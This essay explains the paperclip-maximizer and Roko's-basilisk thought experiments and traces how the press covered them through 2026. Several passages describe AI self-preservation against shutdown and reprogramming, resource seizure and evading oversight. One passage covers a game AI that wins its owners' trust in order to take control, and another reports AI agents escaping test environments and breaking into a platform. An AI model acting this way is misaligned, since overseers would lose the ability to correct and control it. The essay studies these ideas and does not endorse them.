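# How Exotic Thought Experiments Have Shaped Outside Perceptions of AI Safety Research

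## What the thought experiments say and what they were meant to show

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Some of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. When researchers began writing about this in the early 2000s, they had no very capable machines to study, so they argued from imagined cases. Two of these became well known outside the field. In one, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the world into them. In the other, Roko's basilisk, a future AI tortures people who knew it could exist and did not help create it.

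Many people find both stories bizarre, and people have long argued about whether they hurt or helped the field. In that argument, it is easy to confuse three things: a particular story, the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and the reputation of those who make the claim. A person can laugh at the paperclip story and still worry about extinction, or find the reasoning sound and still distrust the community behind it. Much of that community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

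### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and offered what he called "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas" about it. The paper mentions paperclips twice, briefly. The first mention illustrates that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist any attempt to change it. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips. It converts first the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip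 factories.

Bostrom's paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible," and he did not use the example to argue for a halt. He thought people would probably develop it sooner or later, and that it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

Who first said "paperclips" remains unclear. The writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky in a podcast, transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, but "It could still be Bostrom." Somebody had searched the archives of an old mailing list for him, and if the idea started there, he was the first to use the word. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry that LessWrong also carries, first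 credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. In a LessWrong discussion, No77e's *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023), one commenter traced the idea to a reported Yudkowsky message of 11 March 2003, but noticed that Bostrom's paper came out the same year and gave up trying to establish which came first. Bostrom has the better claim to the first academic publication. The mailing list may well have come earlier, but the years alone do not settle the order.

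Yudkowsky's short reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each clip for as many seconds as it lasts. The agent prefers a hundred clips that last eleven seconds each, which score 1,100, to ten clips that last a hundred seconds each, which score 1,000. Human beings neither add to the score nor subtract from it.

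The story needs two separate claims to get from this scoring rule to the end of the world, and Bostrom (2012) stated both carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It supports the step in which a highly intelligent machine has a stupid goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he left open whether an agent with a pointless goal would count as fully rational in some richer sense. He also allowed exceptions in extreme cases, such as a very simple mind, which could not hold a very complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

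Yudkowsky's way of making this plausible, in the conversation with Harris, was to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would turn out to be very good at making paperclips. They would go on growing food and doing science, because both would help. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans, and nothing about the plans would need to be less intelligent. (Yudkowsky has some reservations about the word "orthogonal", since humans who become smarter may well change what they value.)

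The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a real AI is to end up with a goal like this, and Bostrom did not claim otherwise. Arguments for existential risk often rely on a stronger version. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay that Peter Salib co-wrote, describes this version, which treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals and assumes that few of those goals are compatible with human survival. One can accept the modest thesis and reject the stronger one, for instance because AI developers train language models on human text and do not draw goals at random.

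The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming smarter, better technology, and more resources. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to seek each of these, since it would make fewer paperclips if somebody switched it off or reprogrammed it. This step of the argument explains why people die, which happens as a side effect. In a point-by-point reply to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces the usual formula, which is that the machine bears people no ill will, but their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, so sparing them would mean making fewer. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality premise too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

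Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that a very wide range of goals would lead to unlimited acquisition of resources, applies to a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. He noted that an agent that lacked easy ways to use extra resources, or that competed with equals, might not find expansion worthwhile.

Because the two claims are separate, listeners object at different points. Yudkowsky told Harris about two sorts of newcomer. Those who greatly respect intelligence readily believe that an AI could be very powerful, but cannot see why it would want to make paperclips. Others, who think of computers as lifeless things that do as they are told, can accept that it would make paperclips but not that it could be so powerful. *Superintelligence 12* (a 2014 instalment of a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*) contrasts Bostrom's view with a passage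 by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." That is very close to the orthogonality thesis, but Pinker drew the opposite conclusion, that a clever machine would have no particular wish to dominate anyone, since he traced that wish to natural selection. He disputes the second step, and Bostrom would reply that the machine needs no such wish, only a goal that more resources would serve.

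### Exactly one million paperclips

In the version that AI Frontiers retells, the obvious fix of giving the AI a more modest goal does not work. The AI aims to make exactly one million paperclips, and it still converts the solar system into infrastructure for counting them. The scenario, though it sounds like a joke, has some arithmetic behind it.

Let the machine's utility be 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 if not. Its expected utility is then just its probability of having succeeded. After the production run it is 99.9% sure, so stopping is worth 0.999. Suppose it can run a check that has an even chance of catching a mistake, if there is one, and suppose it then corrects what it finds. The chance of a surviving mistake falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, and expected utility rises to 0.9995. If each later check also catches half of what the earlier ones missed, a second check brings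 it to 0.99975, and ten checks bring it to about 0.999999. In general,

expected utility after n checks = 1 − 0.001 / 2ⁿ

The gain from another check halves each time but never reaches zero. A maximizer always picks the option with the higher number, so it always prefers another check to stopping. However many checks it runs, they can add no more than 0.001 in total.

Checking the count helps only because the machine can correct any mistake it finds. A check might confirm the count or cast doubt on it, and averaged over both results, the machine would expect to be exactly as confident as before. Bostrom makes the same argument in a footnote to the 2012 paper, about an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips.

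He also said that the argument holds only if checking takes away nothing the machine values and no other action has higher expected utility. These are strong assumptions. If each check takes away one millionth of the value of success, the machine stops after nine, because the ninth check adds about two millionths and the tenth would add slightly less than one. A second goal that competes for the same resources would have a similar effect. So would a deadline, because once it has passed, the machine can't change whether it met it. A machine with the rule "stop at 99.9%" never begins checking.

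Even a machine that checks its count forever is harmless if the checking takes few resources. It causes a catastrophe only if it can seize resources on a huge scale, more resources keep making its checks slightly better, and human resistance is no greater a risk to the million paperclips than a miscount.

Members of the LessWrong reading group noticed much of this in 2014. In the notes, the organiser suggested short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil as possible ways to avoid the problem. One commenter cited the economist Herbert Simon's point that people "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough, rather than optimise. The comment ended, "DROP THE PAPERCLIP MAXIMIZERS ALREADY." Another commenter replied that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single thing to maximise.

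Salib's essay points out that large language models do not look like maximizers of any kind, and that it is hard to picture one neurotically recounting the paperclips it has fetched for a user. The essay was describing the models of May 2025, and it warned that training on automatically checkable tasks, rather than on imitating human text, might push later systems back towards stranger behaviour. The million-paperclip argument is valid given its assumptions, but it shows only that a limited goal is not automatically safe, not that an AI with a limited goal would destroy the world.

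### Two readings and a new name

People use the paperclip story to illustrate two different failures. On one reading, a factory owner carelessly tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI obeys literally. AI safety researchers would call this a failure of outer alignment, because the humans specified the wrong goal. On the other reading, the designers were aiming at something sensible, but training gave the AI a goal that no one chose. This is a failure of inner alignment, and "paperclips" stands for whatever worthless thing the AI ends up pursuing.

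A listener who hears about a careless order may conclude that the order only needs better wording, or that nobody would be so foolish as to give it. Better wording would not fix a goal that arises in training, because the machine was never pursuing the order.

The literal reading has a more serious form. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's notion of "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies a request in a destructive way that its makers did not foresee. For example, an AI that aims to make people smile does so by interfering with their facial muscles. Bostrom argues that the AI would know what its makers meant, but that its goal would still be the smile rather than the intention behind it.

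Yudkowsky has repeatedly complained that people who take the paperclip thought experiment literally miss his point. In the original version, as he described it to Harris, an AI had a "randomly rolled utility function" that happened to be maximized by a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. He was answering someone who felt that humans should not stand in the way of smarter beings, since whatever those beings made would surely be worthwhile. He meant the paperclip as an example of something that is worthless no matter how broad-minded one is. As people retold the story, it became one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. Yudkowsky objected that advanced AI would come out of a research laboratory, where people are not dumb enough to tell it to make paperclips.

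Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Twitter in October 2022, calling the lesson of the literal version "false and not valuable." This baffled the LessWrong user No77e, who had seen that version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, popular videos and widely read blogs, and who asked the forum what was wrong with it. One commenter wondered why Yudkowsky had let a popular misreading of his own metaphor stand for a decade. He had in fact objected to it in the Harris conversation four years earlier, apparently with little effect. Another commenter argued that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer, so people who rightly dismiss the example may go on to dismiss AI risk as well. This is a guess about how listeners reason, and the commenter offered no evidence for it.

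The literal reading was only partly a distortion. The programmers in Bostrom's 2003 version make an unspecified mistake; they never ask for paperclips. But the same paragraph ends by warning us to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it, so readers who thought of genies and careless wishes had a basis in the text. The evidence for Yudkowsky's original intention is mostly his own later account. The wiki's editors seem to have noticed this, since they replaced a flat statement of the "originally intended lesson" with one about what Yudkowsky "has since stated."

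They also tried to fix the problem by changing the name. LessWrong's entry was still titled *Paperclip Maximizer* in September 2020, but by 5 April 2023 it had become *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, with a historical note on the misreading. The squiggles are Yudkowsky's molecular shapes, which could not be mistaken for a product someone had ordered. Some readers disliked the change. One argued that the paperclip maximizer, as people now understand it, is a different idea, and that an idea's origin gives nobody the right to dictate its present meaning. Another thought the paperclips were a good story for beginners and had yet to see any argument that squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else. The new name has not displaced the old one, to judge by the title of the 2025 AI Frontiers essay, and communicators who wanted a replacement have mostly looked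 for other examples.

### Roko's basilisk

The second story began in July 2010 with a post on the LessWrong forum. A user named Roko argued that a future AI might have reason to punish people who had known it could exist and had not done enough to help create it. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because hearing the argument would supposedly endanger the hearer. If the argument worked, it would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm.

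The reasoning is hard to follow without some decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. The standard introduction is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expects you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects you to take both. The money is already in place when you choose. According to causal decision theory, the most popular view among specialists, you should take both boxes, since your choice cannot change what is in them. But people who take both nearly always get only $1,000, while those who take just the second box nearly always get $1 million. Yudkowsky worked on an alternative, timeless decision theory, which lets an agent consider the link between its choice and an accurate prediction of that choice, even though the choice does not cause the prediction.

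The other idea is precommitment, in which an agent binds itself in advance to do something even if it will gain nothing by doing it when the time comes. The usual example is a threat to retaliate, which may deter an attack if the other side believes it, even though carrying it out after an attack may be pure loss.

The Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk combines the two in a story about Alice and Bob. Alice lives now and knows the exact code of Bob, a program that will run in the future. The code makes Bob do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If Alice is certain that Bob will someday exist, she seems to have a reason to pay him before anyone has built him. Alice corresponds to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Bob to the chooser.

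Roko's argument then needs something like the following premises.

1. People will one day build a superintelligence with enough power to punish whomever it likes.
2. It will be benevolent, in the sense that it pursues what humanity would want on fuller reflection. (Yudkowsky's name for this goal was "coherent extrapolated volition".) Since it would do so much good, it would want people to have created it as early as possible.
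3. It will use a decision theory on which its later conduct can influence people who predict that conduct now.
4. Some people today can predict it well enough for a threat to reach them, above all those who have thought about this very argument.
5. The threat would lead some of them to give more money to the cause.

These premises seem to imply that the AI would precommit to punishing people who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called it the "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of this design. He was criticising Yudkowsky's proposal for a benevolent AI, though outsiders later took him to be promoting it.

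The main objection is that the AI would have no reason to carry out the torture. By the time it exists, the people it wanted to influence have already helped or not helped, so torturing them would use up resources without changing the past. Under causal decision theory, this objection is enough to defeat the argument.

The first reply to the basilisk does not quite refute it for someone who accepts premise 3, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014. Theories that allow cooperation without a causal link also cast doubt on that reply. He still thought the argument failed, because the AI would get everything it wanted if people merely believed the threat, and would then do best not to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, a person would need extremely detailed knowledge of the AI's reasoning, which Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had, himself included. Premise 4 therefore fails. A sensible Alice could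 also adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail, so that Bob would gain nothing by threatening her. Finally, an AI that tortures people for giving too little to charity hardly seems benevolent, so the conclusion conflicts with premise 2.

Other LessWrong users also broadly rejected the argument, according to the Alignment Forum's entry. This is the community's own account, and it was hard for outsiders to check because Yudkowsky had deleted the post and its comments. Roko did report that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea, and the forum user Gwern later wrote that "only a few" members seemed to take it very seriously. Still, according to the entry, people who say LessWrong believed in the basilisk have cited no evidence beyond the moderation itself.

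The two stories have therefore had different roles. AI safety researchers use the paperclip maximizer to illustrate claims that many of them hold, and those claims don't depend on the paperclips. The basilisk is itself an argument, with the scenario as its conclusion. Few people in the field ever accepted it, and no case for AI safety research depends on it. It also doesn't involve human extinction, since the AI in it is supposed to be benevolent. If the paperclip maximizer puts people off, they are reacting to an example researchers chose to use. Any harm from the basilisk would have to come from the people researchers associated with, or from how the forum handled the post.

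### Credibility, recruitment and policy influence

Whether the stories did damage depends on whether the question is about the field's credibility, recruitment or policy influence. Credibility is the willingness of outsiders, including other AI researchers, journalists, officials and the public, to treat the field's claims as worth examining and its members as competent. Recruitment concerns who takes up the work and who considers it but goes elsewhere. Policy influence is the extent to which governments act, or decline to act, because of the field's arguments.

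A strange and memorable story might attract a few hundred people who enjoy strange ideas while convincing many more that the whole subject is science fiction. For a small field short of researchers, that could be a good trade for a while, but a bad one later, when the field needs votes in a legislature.

The effect of an exotic story depends on what would have happened if the same people had made the same claim without it. A legislator who jokes about paperclips and then votes against an AI safety bill may have been put off by the story. But the legislator may also find the idea of extinction absurd in any wording, or object to what the bill would cost, and the joke may just be an easy way to say so. Similarly, a student who reads about paperclips and joins the field might have joined after reading a plainer account. Counting jokes or converts cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

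A useful comparison would have the same speaker give similar people the same message, with the paperclip story for some and without it for the rest. The version without the story would have to explain instrumental convergence just as well, or the comparison would partly measure the loss of a good explanation. Such an experiment would still miss one advantage of odd stories, which is that people repeat them. Some people who heard about AI risk through the paperclip story would otherwise have heard nothing about it, but everyone in the experiment receives one version or the other.

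## How the press covered the paperclip maximizer, 2003 to 2026

Few people outside the field have read Bostrom's paper. Most of those who know the paperclip story probably got it from a news article, a blog post or a game. These sources are dated, so researchers can trace how the story spread and who explained it properly, made it a joke or got it wrong. Finding out what readers concluded, or whether they read past the headline, is much harder.

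### From *Superintelligence* to the strawberry fields

For about ten years, the press seems to have written very little about the paperclip maximizer. The people who repeated the story were mostly philosophers, mailing-list regulars and LessWrong users. A newspaper may have mentioned it early on, but journalists began telling it regularly only after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014.

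Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, helped make the book news. That August he recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon." Musk's image was at least as exotic as Bostrom's, and he gave no argument for it, though reporters could find one in the book.

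Kathleen Miles (2014) interviewed Bostrom for *Artificial Intelligence May Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, in the Huffington Post. In a few sentences, he gave both of the story's reasons for getting rid of people: they might switch the machine off, and their atoms could become paper clips. In this version, nobody gives the AI a foolish order, and Bostrom does not explain where its goal came from.

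The idea also spread without the paperclips. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), Tim Urban's two-part post on the popular blog Wait But Why, opens its second part with a quotation from Bostrom. It then tells the story of Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write friendly notes to customers in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and goes on writing notes. The goal was sensible for a machine of modest ability and became lethal only as Turry grew more capable, which makes the story harder to dismiss with "nobody would be so stupid". But a company still chooses the goal, so the story is closer to the careless-order reading than to Yudkowsky's.

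In 2017, Maureen Dowd reported Elon Musk's version of the thought experiment in a Vanity Fair article, *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*. In his version, a self-improving AI that only wants to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields, and Musk ended with the Beatles title "Strawberry Fields Forever." He told it as a joke, though he was among those most worried about the danger.

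### *Universal Paperclips*

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. At first the screen shows little except a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys wire and clip-making machines, and then invests in processors and memory.

Universal Paperclips teaches instrumental convergence by giving the player reasons to act on it. More computing power leads to more paperclips, but the AI's human owners limit how much it can have until they trust it more. Curing cancer increases their trust, and curing male pattern baldness increases it further. Once the AI no longer needs anyone's trust, it takes control with a fleet of hypnotic drones and converts the Earth into paperclips. Self-replicating probes then do the same to the rest of the universe. The player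 ends up harming people just by trying to make more paperclips, without ever being told to harm anyone.

Adam Rogers (2017) reported on the game *Universal Paperclips* for Wired in *The Way the World Ends*, taking the idea behind it seriously and tracing it to Bostrom. About 450,000 people had played the game within eleven days. That count is better evidence of exposure than newspaper circulation would be, since people had to play the game to be counted. It does not show how many of them connected the game with real AI, because a player could finish with a good grasp of the argument or just remember enjoying it.

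The AI in Lantz's game starts out as a business tool, so the game also established the factory version more firmly in popular culture. That version was easy to read as a story about a company, and two months later the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used Musk's strawberry example to argue that Silicon Valley was describing itself.

### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter in which it asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May hundreds of experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two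 most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence does not explain how AI would kill anybody, which is probably one reason so many people could sign it. Cade Metz (2023) tried to explain this for the New York Times in *How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?* Metz introduced the paper clips as a simple metaphor that worried researchers like to use, in which someone asks a machine to make as many paper clips as possible and it turns everything, including humanity, into paper clip factories. To connect this to the real world, Metz described how companies might let AI systems run power grids, stock markets and weapons. Metz also quoted a computer scientist who thought "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk.

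Metz explained the story fairly and did not make it stand for everything researchers feared. But he gave the version in which the disaster begins with a careless order. In Time magazine that March, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) had warned that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, without specifying what.

By the end of the year, the paper clip had become a familiar symbol among people who worked on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that an Anthropic employee had sent thousands of paper clips in the shape of OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's offices as a prank. People who worked on AI understood the joke, but a newspaper reader would have needed an explanation and might also have wondered how seriously these companies took the end of the world.

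### What researchers have counted

Individual articles show how journalists told the paperclip maximizer story, but not how common it was. Measuring that requires a content analysis, in which researchers sample articles and code each one by fixed rules. Several teams have done this for AI coverage, but they mostly counted broader topics than the paperclip maximizer.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) examined New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. Paid online workers read paragraphs that mentioned AI, rated how optimistic or pessimistic each was, and marked particular hopes and fears. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though fear of losing control of AI became more common in the later years.

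*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) coded 399 articles that five major papers published between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and the articles discussed benefits more often than risks. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found something similar in Britain. It examined 760 articles from six outlets over eight months of 2018, and nearly 60% were about industry's products, announcements and initiatives. Musk appeared in 12%, or roughly ninety articles, though an article can mention Musk without mentioning extinction.

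The balance may have shifted after ChatGPT. "What they're not telling you about ChatGPT" (Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, 2023) analysed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that impending danger was a recurring theme. Headlines are usually more alarming than their articles, so this is weak evidence about the articles' content.

None of these four studies gives a figure for the paperclip story, or for pictures and mentions of the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film. The nearest category, loss of control, is much broader. The studies support only the conclusion that, until at least 2018, a typical reader of AI news read far more about product launches than about doomsday scenarios of any kind. We can't tell from them whether the paperclip story appeared in one in five articles about existential risk or one in a hundred. A researcher could find out fairly easily by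 sampling such articles and coding whether each mentions the story, explains it, jokes about it, or traces the goal to a careless order.

### September 2026

The claim that AI could cause human extinction then reached probably its largest audience so far, without the paperclip example.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge body of text. In a series of posts on X explaining his resignation, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", possibly by the end of the decade.

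Two days later, Forlini's commentary for Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), reported over 150 million views for the post that opened the series. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), published the same day, reproduced the post containing the words "kill us all", which had 24.1 million views, about a sixth as many. The two counts may have been taken some hours apart, but it looks as if most of the 150 million views were of the resignation and the accusation, and as if many people who read the line about everyone dying saw it through the press. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several.

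Other signs suggest that the news travelled well beyond the usual audience. Friends of Forlini's, reporters who did not cover technology, asked her in a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse" for the first time. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Pearl (2026) noted in the Gizmodo article *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon had a Wikipedia entry within a day. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, so the coverage was not entirely spontaneous.

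Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, a difference readers could easily miss. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a Scripps News explainer, ran with a summary saying that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which might mean either.

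The tone of the coverage varied. The Associated Press account of the resignation, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), was sober. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked below its headline that the odds were slightly lower than those of the New York Jets reaching the playoffs. Pearl thought Coxon's most famous sentence would sound best from someone at a campfire with a flashlight under their chin. A columnist in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) complained of a "tidal wave" of coverage by journalists who had little idea how serious the threat was. The message drew plenty of ridicule even though it didn't mention paperclips, so writers who find the extinction claim absurd don't need an absurd example to mock it.

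Some of the exotic imagery came from Coxon. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* quoted him saying the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator.'" On television he talked about hacking, persuasion, bioweapons and a million drones activating at once.

Coxon told Wired that this warning got through when earlier ones had not mostly because of timing, and pointed to recent cases of AI agents escaping from the closed environments in which companies test them. Forlini also mentioned the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as worries about jobs and data centres, and Hubinger's quick support. The episode shows that a warning about extinction can reach a mass audience without the paperclips, but too many things were changing at once to tell whether leaving them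 out helped.

### The paperclips return

Coxon's posts, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, lacked specifics. Forlini mainly criticized the posts for giving the public and regulators no specific examples to act on. Explainers followed within a day.

Some articles explained the danger without the paperclip maximizer. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by Axios on 9 September, Scribner (2026) wrote that people might use AI to build weapons, or that a rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Much of this is instrumental convergence, though Scribner did not use the term. Scribner also introduced readers to p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and warned that there is no scientific way to calculate it.

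Other writers focused on the paperclips themselves. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing…* (2026), published on 12 September, presents the scenario literally in its headline. The line underneath makes the serious point that an AI need not be evil to destroy us, then adds that some "might just want to make office equipment." A picture of a robot army comes with another joke about stationery. Later that day, a Greek technology site ran an explainer by Amprazis (2026), *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες*, which still connects the story with Bostrom and whose title describes a super-intelligent AI that "just wants to make paperclips".

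The most widely distributed version was probably *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), written for the Associated Press on 23 September. It ran in the Winnipeg Free Press, on ABC News and on a computer security site that credited it to the Associated Press. A week later, Claims Journal ran it for readers who handle insurance claims, under the title *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

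The opening sentence lists three ways researchers have warned that AI could wipe out humanity: by designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war or, in "one thought experiment", turning the whole planet into paper clip factories. The 2023 statement had listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war to show that it belonged with recognised dangers. Here the third item is paper clip factories, which look odd beside the other two.

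The article's passage on nuclear war cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in the command systems. The passage on bioweapons describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with mutations that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. By contrast, the only worked example under "Runaway AI" is the paperclip maximizer, sourced only to Bostrom's 2003 paper. This is strange, because the break-in at Hugging Face had just given reporters a real case of AI agents acting without permission. Nobody died in the break-in, so it could not illustrate extinction, but it would have shown readers that the problem was not entirely imaginary.

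The two reporters did explain the story, and without mockery. They wrote that the AI would be dangerous because humans might get in the way of its goal, not because it was malicious, which is the right lesson. But they also made some mistakes. In their version, as Claims Journal reprinted it, someone has "told" the AI to produce as many paper clips as possible, whereas in Bostrom's version programmers make a mistake in designing its goals. They also presented the story as an illustration of a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable but has lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom's paper describes that as a separate and subtler outcome. Finally, they treated superintelligence as another name for artificial general intelligence, which Scribner had called the forerunner of superintelligence.

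These mistakes may matter more than other outlets' jokes, because readers can recognise a joke, but a subscriber in Winnipeg or at an insurance office had no easy way to notice the errors.

Critics of the coverage mostly complained that it was credulous. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. That is too harsh on the Associated Press explainer, which reminded readers that AI is not human and is neither good nor evil. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Ball complained more narrowly that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from. He described an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god."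 Ball also pointed out that these ideas were not new, since Bostrom had published his book twelve years earlier.

Even people who write about AI for a living do not necessarily absorb old arguments about it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a piece for the technology site VentureBeat, Carl Franzen (2026) reasoned that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. The orthogonality thesis denies this, and the paperclip story is largely meant to illustrate it. Franzen may have known the story and found it unconvincing, or he may never have encountered it as an argument. It is hard to tell which, even though he explained his reasoning at length, and impossible to tell for the millions who only read the headlines.

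By October the paperclip story could stand for the whole debate. Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) used it in the title, though the essay was about what, if anything, thought experiments can teach us about AI. Larson discussed it alongside Leibniz's thinking mill and Einstein's ride along a beam of light.

Examples without paperclips can also suggest that the danger of AI lies in careless instructions. On 5 December Live Science published an extract from a book by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) uses the example of the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the editors' summary describes the danger as a "poorly thought out prompt". Midas is a more familiar and dignified figure than the paperclip maximizer. But he got precisely what he asked for, so a reader may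 still conclude that the answer is to ask more carefully.

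## How Roko's basilisk became a news story

The paperclip story reached the press through a book, but Roko's basilisk got there through a forum post that almost nobody had time to read. The argument persuaded very few people, and it became famous mostly because of how people handled and retold it.

### The post and the deletion

On 23 July 2010 Roko, then a prolific and well-respected LessWrong user, published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Long extracts survive in the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, whose editors debunk pseudoscience and have often criticised LessWrong. The post was about how people could give enough to fighting existential risk without ruining their lives. The day before, Roko had written about donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away so much of the couple's money.

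In the one paragraph that became famous, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that a benevolent superintelligence would punish people for giving too little. He wrote that the future might be a world of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem, but a living hell for perhaps the least generous half of those who were trying to help.

Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so some version of the buyer is sure to win. Roko reasoned that the buyer would therefore have met the AI's demand for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered, "sure".

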